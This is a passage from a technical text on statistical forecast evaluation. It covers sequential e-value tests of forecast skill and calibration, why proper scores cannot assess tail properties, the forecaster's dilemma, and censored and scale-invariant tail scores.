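An ordinary one-sided test divides the total score difference by its standard error and rejects equal skill if the ratio exceeds 1.645. When the forecasts are equally good, the test rejects about 5% of the time at any single moment chosen in advance. Each extra look adds another chance of a false rejection. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 yes-or-no outcomes with two equally good forecasts. A 5% t-test that could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 outcomes rejected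 equal skill in 12% of the runs. With unlimited looks, a false rejection is certain. If the score differences are independent, the ratio after $100n$ outcomes has a correlation of only 0.1 with the ratio after $n$, so each look spaced this far apart adds a nearly independent 5% chance of rejection.

Checking the scores right after an event also biases the comparison toward the forecast that gave the higher rate for that event, because it has just gained on the other. In the two-event example, the Hawkes forecast trailed by 0.36 nats just before the event at day 4.2 and led by 0.57 nats just after it.

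### The score difference as a fair bet

The log score has a solution built in. Let forecasts A and B have conditional intensities $a(t)$ and $b(t)$, and let $D(t)$ be A's total score minus B's up to time $t$, including the silence since the last event. Define

$$M(t)=e^{D(t)}=\prod_{t_i\le t}\frac{a(t_i)}{b(t_i)}\;\exp\left(-\int_0^t[a(u)-b(u)]\,du\right).$$

This is the likelihood ratio of A to B, and it starts at 1. Suppose that B is the true law of the events. In a short slice of length $\Delta$, an event occurs with probability $b\Delta$ and multiplies $M$ by $a/b$. Otherwise $M$ is multiplied by about $1-(a-b)\Delta$. The expected factor is

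$$b\Delta\cdot\frac{a}{b}+(1-b\Delta)\,[1-(a-b)\Delta]\approx a\Delta+1-b\Delta-a\Delta+b\Delta=1.$$

Marks do not change this. Each mark contributes a factor $f_A(y)/f_B(y)$, whose average under B is $\int f_A(y)\,dy=1$. So whatever has happened up to now, the expected future value of $M$ is its present value. A process with this property is a martingale, and $M$ is also never negative. It behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on A at odds that are fair if B is right. (If A allows outcomes that B rules out, the average factor can fall below 1, which only makes the test more cautious.)

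Now let the gambler stop as soon as the capital reaches 20, or at the end of the window if it never does. No stopping rule can raise the expected capital in a fair game, so it is still at most 1. The capital is at least 20 in every run that reaches 20 and at least 0 in all others. Therefore

$$20\cdot P(M\text{ ever reaches }20)\le1,\qquad P(M\text{ ever reaches }20)\le0.05.$$

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Since $\ln 20=2.996$, an analyst can reject B at the 5% level the first time A leads by 3.0 nats, however often they check. The threshold at the 1% level is 4.6 nats. Abraham Wald based his sequential probability ratio test on the same ratio in the 1940s (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*). Such a running measure of evidence is now called an e-process. It starts at 1, stays non-negative, and has an expected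 value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the analyst stops.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked the bound in 10,000 simulated runs of up to 500 fair coin tosses, with A giving heads a probability of 0.65. The ratio reached 20 in 4.2% of the runs. It reached 20 in 22.5% of the runs when they instead refitted A's probability to all the tosses so far, including the ones being scored. A may learn from past events, but it has to fix each forecast before the outcome is known.

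The guarantee can also fail if a score leaves out the integral or for some other reason does not come from a genuine density. Picking the best of several rivals after the fact also breaks the guarantee. For example, if one gambler bets everything on heads and another bets everything on tails, the richer of the two has always doubled the stake after one toss. Averaging the rivals' ratios preserves the guarantee. With ten rivals, one of them then needs a ratio of up to 200, a lead of 5.3 nats, to reject B by itself.

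### What a lead of 3.0 nats proves

Rejecting B shows that B is not the true law, but not that A is. If conditions change, A might lead by 3.0 nats in one year and B by the same amount in a later year, and we would then reject both.

Nor does it show that A is nearer the truth than B. Take the weekly forecasts of 1% and 2% again, with the 1% forecast as B, and let the true chance be 1.4%. B is then nearer the truth, both in percentage points and by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and A loses 0.0003 nats a week on average. That drift is tiny compared with the jump of 0.693 nats at each event. To find the chance that A nevertheless leads by 3.0 nats at some point, solve

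$$0.014\,e^{0.693r}+0.986\,e^{-0.01015r}=1$$

for the positive root, $r=0.088$. This makes $e^{rD}$ a martingale under the true chance of 1.4%. The lead at the first crossing lies between 3.0 and 3.7 nats, so the same stopping argument puts the probability of ever crossing between $e^{-3.7r}$ and $e^{-3.0r}$, or 72% and 77%. The worse forecast will probably reject the better one if the window stays open long enough. This is not a false alarm, because B really is wrong.

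When forecast B is averaged over posterior draws, the hypothesis under test is that events follow B's whole predictive distribution, including the posterior weights of the parameter values. This is narrower than the hypothesis that B's model contains the truth. If the true parameter value has a weight of 1%, for example, a rival that uses only this value can lead by up to $\ln 100=4.6$ nats, which is enough to reject B even though its model contains the truth. Polson and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for Bayes factors, where the guarantee holds under the averaged distribution and covering every parameter value separately takes a different construction.

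### How long a decision takes

If A is true and the outcomes are independent with the same distribution, A's lead grows by an average of $\mu$ nats per outcome, where $\mu$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of B from A. The expected lead when the analyst stops is $\mu$ times the expected number of outcomes. It also equals $\ln 20$ plus the average overshoot, the amount by which the last step carries the lead past the threshold. So, as Polson and colleagues show for a general threshold, the expected time to a decision is roughly

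$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mu}.$$

For a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads tested against a fair one, the formula gives 65.6 tosses. Their 200,000 simulated runs averaged 68.2 tosses, with a standard deviation of 53.

The wait is much longer for rare events. If the true weekly chance is 2% and B forecasts 1%, then $\mu=0.0039$ and the formula gives 765 weeks. The overshoot can add at most 177 weeks, so the expected wait is between about 15 and 18 years. The wait can be shorter by chance, since five events are enough if they all come in the first 51 weeks. The formula assumes independence, so it is only a rough guide when events cluster.

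The test may never reject B if A is badly chosen. When neither forecast is true, A's log score falls behind B's on average if A's divergence from the truth is larger. Polson and colleagues simulated tosses of a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads, where B forecast 0.50 and A forecast 0.80. A's score fell behind B's by an average of 0.154 nats per toss, and none of 500 runs rejected the incorrect B within 300 tosses.

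### Testing whether B forecasts at least as well as A

People choosing between forecasts usually know that both are wrong and want the better one, so the natural null hypothesis is that B forecasts at least as well as A. A test of this hypothesis based on the ratio $M$ cannot guarantee that the probability of a false rejection is at most 5%, as the example with a true chance of 1.4% shows.

Henzi and Ziegel solve the problem for yes-or-no events. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's at one step, and let $c$ be the amount that A loses to B if the outcome that favours B occurs. The evidence at that step is

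$$E=1+\lambda\frac{d}{c},\qquad 0<\lambda\le1,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen before the outcome. Since $d$ is never below $-c$, $E$ is never negative. Its expected value is at most 1 exactly when the expected $d$ is at most 0, that is, when B does at least as well. For forecasts one step ahead, multiplying these factors gives an e-process. The log score needs no fixed bound here, because $c$ follows from the two forecasts at each step and is finite as long as both lie strictly between 0 and 1.

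In the weekly example with B at 1% and A at 2%, $c$ is 0.010 and an event gives $d=0.693$. Setting $\lambda=1$ would multiply the capital by 69 at an event but lose all of it in the first quiet week. If the 2% forecast is right, the capital grows fastest with $\lambda=0.0056$. An event then multiplies the capital by 1.39 and a quiet week multiplies it by 0.994. These factors are the likelihood ratios of 2% against 1.44%, the event probability at which the two forecasts would score equally well on average. Each event adds 0.33 nats of evidence, compared with 0.69 in the test of B as the true law, so a rejection takes at least ten events instead of at least five.

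The exact null hypothesis is also stronger than its short description, because it requires B's expected score, given what was known when the forecasts were issued, to be at least as good as A's at *every* step. Rejecting it shows only that A was better at some step. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecast that gains 0.1 on its rival on average every Sunday and loses 1 on all other days. A powerful test would reject the hypothesis that the rival is always at least as good, though the rival is much better overall. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test mainly for comparing a new method with an established benchmark.

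Choe and Ramdas test a weaker hypothesis: at every time $t$, the average of the expected score differences *up to* $t$ is at most 0. Good days for A can then be offset by bad ones. For differences $d_i$, their e-process is

$$E_t=\exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i\le t}d_i-\psi(\lambda)\sum_{i\le t}(d_i-\gamma_i)^2\right),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\frac{-\ln(1-c\lambda)-c\lambda}{c^2},$$

with $0\le\lambda<1/c$. Here $c$ is a fixed constant, and $\gamma_i$ is a guess at $d_i$ made in advance, such as the average of the earlier differences. The squared term charges for variability, so that a lucky run of erratic scores does not count as skill. Their main theorem requires every difference to lie between $-c/2$ and $c/2$. To show that A is better, the lower limit is enough, provided that the guesses stay at or below $c/2$.

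The two tests can give different results on real data. For one-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, scored with the Brier score, Henzi and Ziegel found an e-value above 100 against the hypothesis that a simplified regression model was always at least as good as a more flexible method. But Choe and Ramdas did not find strong evidence that the flexible method was better on average.

The log score can violate the lower limit, because A can lose any number of nats in one step if it gives the outcome a tiny fraction of the density that B gives it. Choe and Ramdas mention raising every probability below a small floor to that floor. This bounds the score but makes it improper, and the problem is worst for rare events. With a floor of 1%, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 2% chance expects a score of −0.098 from reporting 2% and a better score, −0.092, from reporting zero.

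The Winkler score divides each difference in score between two forecasts by the value that difference would take under the outcome that favours the first forecast, so it can never exceed 1. This keeps the log score usable, but only for yes-or-no events, and the upper limit alone supports only the conclusion that the first forecast is worse. An approximate method needs no bounds, but it becomes accurate only as data accumulate, so it helps little with a handful of events.

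A simple alternative is to test a mixture A′ that gives 90% weight to A's density and 10% to B's. The density of A′ is never below a tenth of B's, so its log score is at most 2.3 nats below B's at each step. The lower limit then holds with $c=4.6$ for any outcome, marks included, and the score stays proper. However, the conclusion applies to A′, not to A.

Even then, a single extreme event can hardly establish which of two forecasts is better on average. With $c=4.6$, $\lambda=0.1$ and guesses of zero, a gain of 6.8 nats at one event adds only 0.34 to the logarithm of the evidence, and a gain of 14 nats lowers it, because the penalty grows with the square of the gain. A single event can still refute a forecast, since the same 6.8 nats would be enough to reject B as the true law at once.

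Detecting a small average difference between forecasters takes a long record. Choe and Ramdas compared betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better average Brier score, by 0.0006 to 0.0027 with 95% confidence, but the advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games. They stress that such a result describes past performance. Extending it to future games requires assuming that the future will resemble the past.

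### Forecasts that look several steps ahead

Multiplying evidence works only if each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier factors. Overlapping forecasts violate this condition. For example, if a seven-day forecast is issued every morning and an event within the seven days doubles the evidence against B, one event falls into seven forecasts. Multiplying their factors would give $2^7=128$ and reject B because of that one event.

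Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into non-overlapping chains, here one for each day of the week. They multiply within each chain and then average the chains, which turns the 128 back into 2. The average is valid at a time fixed in advance. An analyst who stops because of today's value must also count the six forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known, and these could lower the evidence. To reject immediately, the analyst can average the highest value each chain has reached and multiply the usual threshold by $e\ln h$, where $h$ is the number of steps ahead. For $h=7$, the threshold rises from 20 to 106, or from 3.0 to 4.7 nats.

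Arnold and colleagues developed the method to test calibration, a property of a single forecast. Calibration requires outcomes to fall below the forecast's 10% quantile 10% of the time, and so on for every other level. Equivalently, the value $z=F(y)$ of the cumulative forecast curve at the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The test fits a density $f$ to the earlier values of $z$ and multiplies the evidence by $f(z)$ at the next one. If B has density $p_B$, then $p_B(y)\,f(F(y))$ is B's forecast corrected for its past errors, and $\ln f(z)$ is again a log score difference, the corrected forecast's advantage over the original.

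Grob, Daniele and Ziegel applied this test in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (August 2026). They used nine models to forecast annual consumer-price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They trained each model on the first 40% of a region's data and re-estimated it monthly as new data came in. This left 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, ending in April 2025. They treated an e-value of 100 as a clear rejection and compared the results with those of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check for uniformity, on the whole sample.

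The sequential test detected failures that the whole-sample test missed. For one-month forecasts in the euro area, the e-value for a model that summarises many economic series by a few common factors stayed near 1 until late 2022, then rose to about $10^7$ during the inflation surge because the forecasts were too narrow. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to the whole sample, gave a p-value of 0.815. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate, were overconfident in most settings, and their e-values for the United States reached $10^{15}$ to $10^{36}$ around the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models were often surprisingly well calibrated, but their one-month results for the United States show notable evidence against both the no-change forecast and a simple autoregression, mostly from the 1990s.

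An e-value can fall even when the forecast has not improved. The American one-month forecasts of the common-factor model were too wide in the 1990s, when the e-value climbed to about $10^4$. In the early 2000s they were too narrow, yet the e-value fell, because the test was still betting that they were too wide.

The test also lost power at long horizons. For a rolling-mean forecast of euro-area inflation twelve months ahead, the e-value stayed flat while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected with a p-value of 0.01. Splitting the record into twelve chains left only about 14 forecasts in each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rejection is also doubtful, because that test assumes independent values, and year-ahead forecasts issued a month apart overlap heavily.

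## Mathematical limits: what log scores miss in the tails

Suppose excesses over a threshold follow a GPD with scale 1 and shape 0.2, while the forecast is an exponential distribution with the same mean, 1.25. For a GPD excess $Y$, $\ln(1+\xi Y/\sigma)/\xi$ has a standard exponential distribution, so the true density has an expected log score of $-\ln\sigma-(1+\xi)=-1.200$. The exponential forecast's expected score is $-\ln1.25-1=-1.223$, a loss of only 0.023 nats per exceedance. By the same calculation, the loss for any shape between 0 and 1 is $-\ln(1-\xi)-\xi$, whatever the scale.

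The forecast is almost exact for moderately large excesses and badly wrong further out.

| True chance of passing the level | Level | Chance under the exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.92 | 1 in 10.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.56 | 1 in 423 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.9 | 1 in 151,000 |

The exponential forecast understates the chance of passing the 1-in-1,000 level, an excess of 14.9, about 150-fold. Its average loss is still only 0.023 nats, because such excesses are rare and because the exponential density is higher than the true density for excesses between 0.69 and 4.66, which make up 49% of all excesses. Excesses above 14.9 contribute 0.0066 nats of the loss, more than a quarter, but a test window with 100 exceedances has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

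Over 1,000 exceedances, the expected lead of the true density grows to 23 nats, which would normally be more than enough to refute the exponential. The log score therefore detects the error if there are enough events. But it measures the weight of evidence against the forecast, and a loss of 0.023 nats per event does not reveal that one tail probability is wrong by a factor of 150.

The problem is much worse if the forecast is instead exactly right up to 14.9 and exponential beyond, with the correct mean. The excesses over 14.9 follow another GPD with shape 0.2, so the forecast loses an average of 0.023 nats per event above 14.9, or 0.000023 nats averaged over all exceedances. No realistic test window would reveal that the forecast's tail shape is 0 instead of 0.2.

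### Why no proper score separates tail properties

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that other proper scores share this weakness. Their theorem covers the extreme value index, the GPD shape that the excesses approach as the threshold rises. If $F$ has a larger index than the true distribution $G$, then for every proper score and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a forecast with the index of $F$ whose expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The theorem assumes that expected scores are finite and that mixtures of allowed forecasts are also allowed.

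The proof uses the mixture $F_\lambda=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G$. Far enough out, the heavier tail of $F$ dominates, however small its weight $\lambda$, so the mixture has the same tail index as $F$. For small $\lambda$, the mixture's log score is still almost as good as that of the true distribution $G$. Its density is never below $(1-\lambda)$ times the true density, so it loses at most $-\ln(1-\lambda)\approx\lambda$ nats at any outcome.

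For other proper scores, write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected score of forecast $P$ when $Q$ is true. Propriety gives two inequalities: $S(F_\lambda,F_\lambda)\ge S(G,F_\lambda)$ and $S(F,F)\ge S(F_\lambda,F)$. An expected score under the mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under $F$ and $G$, so the two inequalities combine into

$$0\le S(G,G)-S(F_\lambda,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[S(F,F)-S(G,F)\big].$$

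The right side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$, while the index of the mixture stays at that of $F$.

For example, suppose the true excesses are exponential with scale 1, and the forecast mixes this distribution with a GPD of scale 1 and shape 0.5, giving the GPD a weight of 1 in 10,000. Compared with the true distribution, the forecast loses at most 0.0001 nats per event, or 0.1 nats over 1,000 events. Its 1-in-a-billion level is 630 instead of 20.7, but its 1-in-1,000 level is 6.913, close to the true value of 6.908.

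Brehmer and Strokorb call a property with this behaviour a max-functional, because its value for any mixture is the larger of the values for the two components. Other examples are the largest possible outcome and a standard coefficient for how strongly two quantities tend to be extreme together. Asking forecasters to report such a property directly does not help, because no scoring function makes its true value the unique best report. If one did so for the extreme value index, the expected advantage of reporting 0.5 over 0 would change linearly, from negative to positive, as a mixture's weight shifted from a distribution with index 0 to one with index 0.5. The two reports would then tie at some intermediate weight, but that mixture has index 0.5, so 0.5 should be the only best report. The variance has no such scoring function either, but a forecaster can report the mean and the mean square,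 which together determine it. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved reports determines the extreme value index in this way.

The theorem applies to Bayesian forecasts because a predictive density averaged over posterior draws is a mixture. If 3,999 of 4,000 draws have shapes below 0.3 and one has a shape of 0.9, the predictive density has a tail index of 0.9. Dropping that draw could raise the log score of an event by at most 0.00025 nats. An analyst should therefore not report the tail index of a predictive density as confirmed by the log score.

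Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that the same argument would rule out scoring rules for ordinary problems. A forecast that mixes the true distribution with a very wide one, given a tiny weight $\lambda$, can have any variance and still have an expected score close to the best. With $n$ events and a small $n\lambda$, no method can tell the mixture from the truth, because the data almost certainly contain nothing from the wide distribution. They believe scores remain useful for most users of extreme-value statistics, who want to predict next year's maximum or the size of the next exceedance.

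This objection seems right that the cause is a lack of data in the far tail, not a defect of scoring. Brehmer and Strokorb note that the index is often only a tool for extrapolating to a high quantile or to the expected loss beyond it, and that scoring works better for these quantities. The mixture example is consistent with this, since its 1-in-1,000 level hardly moved. However, the opening example has no exotic component, and its error is already 150-fold at the 1-in-1,000 level, so a user who needs that level cannot dismiss this as a problem only at infinity. Using many scores at once does not help either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative result from one proper score to whole classes of them.

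### Unlimited penalties

The log score can also give a forecast an infinite penalty for a single observation. A GPD with scale 1 and shape −0.25 has density $(1-y/4)^3$ up to its endpoint at $-\sigma/\xi=4$ and zero density beyond it. An excess of 3.9 scores −11.1, and an excess of 4.1 scores minus infinity.

Such a severe penalty can be defended because the forecast ruled out something that happened. An engineer who trusted the forecast's endpoint would build a sea wall only for excesses up to 4. In the sequential tests, which treat forecasts as bets, the forecaster offered unlimited odds against any larger excess and went bankrupt when one occurred. Setting a minimum probability would cap the penalty, but it would also make the score improper.

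However, the endpoint often reflects estimation error. Few analysts who estimate a shape of −0.25 from 60 excesses believe that an excess of 4.1 is impossible. A faulty instrument or a rounded record can also push an observation just over the endpoint. Once two forecasts have both scored minus infinity, the log score cannot rank them, even if one had its endpoint at 4 and the other at 1. The forecast with its endpoint at 4 also receives the same score for an excess of 4.1 as for one of 41.

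The expected score also becomes a poor guide to the score an analyst will observe. If the true shape is −0.2 and the scale is 1, the true endpoint is 5, and the probability of an excess above 4 is $0.2^5=0.00032$. A forecast with its endpoint at 4 has an expected score of minus infinity, yet in 73% of test windows with 1,000 exceedances its total score is finite and may look quite good.

Forecasters can mostly avoid scores of $-\infty$ by including their real uncertainty about the shape parameter. With scale 1, a shape of −0.25 puts the upper endpoint at 4, so an excess of 4.1 scores $-\infty$. If 90% of the posterior draws have that shape and 10% have a shape of 0, the same excess scores $\ln(0.1\,e^{-4.1})=-6.4$. A forecaster who has only a single fitted curve can mix in 1% of a heavier-tailed distribution before the test starts. This moves the upper endpoint from 4 to infinity but lowers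 the log score by at most 0.01 nats per event. Densities estimated from simulated outcomes can also be zero for purely numerical reasons, which is a separate problem.

The CRPS remains finite in these cases because it grows only in proportion to the distance beyond the endpoint. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, describe it as less sensitive to tail behaviour than the log score and therefore a more robust check on overall accuracy. That is a good reason to report it as well, but its low sensitivity to the tail is a drawback when the tail is the subject. Deleting the event that makes the log score infinite is worse, because it selects cases by their outcomes.

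### The forecaster's dilemma

People often do this in the opposite direction, by looking at forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. If only the disasters count, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses these cases to introduce this statistical problem.

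The simulation drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. Overall, the outcomes followed a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster knew $\mu$ and the distribution of the noise. An unconditional forecaster always issued the standard normal distribution. An "extremist" had the same knowledge as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their mean log scores, signed so that higher is better, and their scores under a remedy, the censored likelihood score.

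| Forecast | Log score, all cases | Log score, largest 5% only | Censored likelihood score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.164 |
| Unconditional | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.205 |

On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's absurd forecast beats the perfect one. A large outcome usually combines a fairly high $\mu$ with a lot of unpredictable upward noise. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecast also won on the extreme cases. Earthquakes and economic crises are among the least predictable events, so the danger of favouring a bad forecast is greatest for them.

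Giving extreme outcomes more weight has the same defect in a milder form. Suppose that an analyst multiplies the log score by a weight $w(y)$. If the true density is $g$, the expected score of a forecast $f$ is

$$\int w(y)\,g(y)\ln f(y)\,dy.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected log score in a world where outcomes have a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. The best report is therefore

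$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz},$$

and not $g$. If extremes have a true probability of 5% and count ten times as much as other outcomes, the best report gives them $0.5/(0.5+0.95)=34\%$. If only the extremes count, the best report gives them 100%. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

Selecting cases by the *forecast* does not cause this problem. An analyst may look only at the weeks for which a forecast gave at least a 10% chance of an earthquake, because forecasters still get their best expected score in those weeks by reporting what they believe.

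Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four Bayesian models. The simplest predicted each series from its own past values with a constant amount of noise, and a more flexible version let the coefficients and the noise change over time. The other two were versions of these that modelled four economic series jointly. Over all quarters, the flexible single-series model had the best log score for both variables. It scored −0.833 for current-quarter growth, against −1.044 for the simplest model, and −0.047 for inflation, against −0.224.

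They then kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the record. For growth, the simple model now scored better than the flexible one, at −1.626 against −2.016. It also scored better for inflation, at −0.484 against −0.619, though the simpler of the two joint models did best, at −0.424. The restricted scores also made all four models look better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. A threshold-weighted version of the CRPS, which is proper, mostly restored the original ranking. On this score, where lower is better, the flexible model got 0.052 against the simple model's 0.062 for growth, and 0.018 against 0.026 for inflation.

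Only about ten quarters per variable remained in the restricted comparison, so some reversal could be due to chance. The simulation, with some 500 extreme cases, shows that the bias is real. There is evidence that the bias also affects reputations. Lerch and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Denrell and Fang found that the economic forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who did best on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall.

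### The censored likelihood score

A proper score for the tail has to include the cases where nothing extreme happened, without judging the shape of the forecast there. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed such a score in 2011. For a threshold $u$, a density $f$ and its cumulative probability $F$, it is

$$C_u(F,y)=\begin{cases}\ln f(y) & \text{if } y>u,\\[2pt] \ln F(u) & \text{if } y\le u.\end{cases}$$

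This is the log score after merging all outcomes up to $u$ into a single outcome, "not extreme". It is proper for the same reason as the censored score for waiting times. In the simulation above, it ranked the three forecasts correctly.

The score is the sum of the log score of the yes-or-no forecast of an exceedance and, when an exceedance occurs, the log score of its size under the conditional density $f(y)/[1-F(u)]$. The second part is proper by itself, so scoring GPD excesses alone does not reward exaggerated sizes. But Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, point out that this part ignores the probability of an exceedance. A forecaster who gives extremes a 50% chance gets the same score on it as one who gives them 5%, if both forecast the same distribution of sizes.

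The sequential score for marked events is a censored likelihood score in continuous time. It scores each exceedance by its full density and each interval without an exceedance only by the probability that none occurs. Leaving out those intervals brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

A sharp threshold can be replaced by a weight $w(y)$ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The score then becomes

$$w(y)\ln f(y)+[1-w(y)]\ln\Big(1-\int w(z)f(z)\,dz\Big).$$

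Holzmann and Klar show how to build many such scores, by adding a strictly proper score for the yes-or-no part to a strictly proper score for the renormalised density. De Punder and colleagues (2026), as Wu and Griffin report, generalised the censored likelihood construction itself and showed how to localise any strictly proper score in the same way. The CRPS gives a simple illustration of the principle. Move every outcome below $u$, and all the forecast probability there, to the point $u$. The ordinary CRPS of the censored forecast is then

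$$\int_u^\infty\big[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big]^2dz,$$

where the indicator is 1 if $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise. This is the threshold-weighted CRPS from the economic study. It works for forecasts that have no density, and an outcome beyond a forecast's endpoint does not make it infinite. A censored *log* score still has the infinite penalties of the original.

An analyst also has to compute the censored likelihood score from the actual predictive density. In the economic study, Lerch and colleagues computed the ordinary log score by replacing each predictive distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. They proved that this shortcut makes the censored likelihood score improper.

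### Do tail scores detect better forecasts?

Lerch and colleagues found little evidence that a score that concentrates on the tail is better at identifying the forecast with the better tail. They drew data from a standard normal distribution and tested that distribution as a forecast against a heavier-tailed Student t distribution with the same variance. As they moved the threshold outwards, they increased the sample size to keep the expected number of observations in the tail at five. At extreme thresholds, a one-sided test using the plain log score had much higher power than tests using weighted scores.

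The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains the result. If one of two fully specified forecasts is true, the most powerful test at a given error rate uses the ratio of their densities for all the data. The logarithm of that ratio is the ordinary log score difference, and censoring discards part of it.

Lerch and colleagues then tried a setting designed to favour tail scores, with 100 observations per sample and two forecasts that differed only above zero. One forecast was an equal mixture of the truth and a wrong distribution, and the other was the wrong distribution, so the mixture was better under any proper score. When the truth was normal and the wrong distribution had a heavier tail, the censored likelihood score and the threshold-weighted CRPS selected the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the truth had the heavier tail, they selected the mixture less often as the threshold rose,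 and selected the worse, light-tailed forecast more often.

This happens because, when no observation falls in the tail, the forecast that gave the tail the least probability scores best. If none of 100 observations exceeds the threshold, a forecast with a tail probability of 0.1% beats one with 1% by $100\ln(0.999/0.99)=0.9$ nats. Even if 1% is correct, there is a 37% chance of seeing no exceedance. The censored score is still proper, since on average the correct forecast gains more from the occasional exceedance than it loses the rest of the time, but a typical short record favours forecasts that understate the tail. The plain log score has no threshold to set too high, but it also favours light tails when a record contains no large events.

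Holzmann and Klar reply that this comparison misses the purpose of a tail score, which is to ignore how well a forecast describes small losses when only large ones matter. The hypotheses to compare then specify the density in the tail and leave its shape elsewhere open. Holzmann and Klar show that the optimal test for such hypotheses uses the difference in censored likelihood scores. In Lerch and colleagues' specially designed setting, all the forecasts were already correct on the non-tail side, so ignoring that region could not help.

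Suppose 5% of outcomes are exceedances, and two forecasts both have this probability right. Forecast A has the correct tail but loses 0.05 nats on each ordinary outcome. Forecast B is exact for ordinary outcomes but has the exponential tail from the opening example. The full log score favours B by 0.046 nats per outcome, while the censored score favours A by 0.0012. For a user who needs the tail, the full score therefore favours the wrong forecast by a wide margin. The censored score favours the right one on average, but the difference is so small that it could be established in few test windows.

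It seems best to report both and to fix the threshold before seeing the test data. The threshold should be low enough for the window to contain a fair number of exceedances, even if the user cares about a higher level. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues add that the user of the forecasts, not the forecaster, should choose the weight.

### Averaging over places with different scales

When an analyst averages the CRPS over many stations, those with the heaviest rain can also dominate the average, because the CRPS has the units of the outcome. If an extreme day's rain is 40 mm at one station and 200 mm at another, a forecast that is 10% too wide loses five times as much at the second.

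Ólafsdóttir and colleagues build on local scale invariance, which Bolin and Wallin introduced in 2023. A score has this property if a small error in location or spread, measured relative to the true scale, receives the same penalty whatever that scale is. The log score is locally scale invariant. The censored likelihood score has only a weaker form, tail-scale invariance, in which the property holds for the distribution of outcomes given that they exceed the threshold. It cannot have the full property because the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold changes with the scale.

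The threshold-weighted CRPS lacks even the weaker property, so they constructed a scaled version. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from the forecast, and let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between $x$ and $x'$ after raising any value below $u$ to $u$. The score, for which higher is better, is

$$-\frac{E\,d(X,y)}{E\,d(X,X')}-\frac12\ln E\,d(X,X').$$

The first term divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by the forecast's spread. The second penalises a large spread, so that nobody can gain by making the forecast wider. The score is proper, and it can be computed from simulated outcomes without a density.

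In a simulation with 50,000 draws, the forecast had twice the true scale, and the threshold was a fixed quantile of the true distribution. As the true scale grew, the average loss and its variability both grew under the threshold-weighted CRPS but stayed constant under the scaled version. In a second simulation with two places, one with twice the scale of the other, the unscaled score depended mainly on the forecast for the larger-scale place, while the scaled score depended almost equally on both forecasts.

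Whether places should be treated equally depends on how the forecasts are used. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that buildings and drains are adapted to local conditions, so a given relative error matters as much in a dry place as in a wet one. An insurer who adds up losses in dollars has good reason to weight the larger-scale places more heavily. Scale invariance does not add information about the far tail, and Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem also applies to scale-invariant scores.

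### Checking tail calibration

Since a score compresses everything into one number, it is worth checking the tail directly. Allen and colleagues propose two checks above a high threshold $t$. The first concerns how often exceedances occur. For forecasts $F_1,\dots,F_n$ and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the occurrence ratio is

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above }t}{\sum_{i=1}^n[1-F_i(t)]},$$

the observed number of exceedances divided by the number that the forecasts implied. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave exceedances too little probability.

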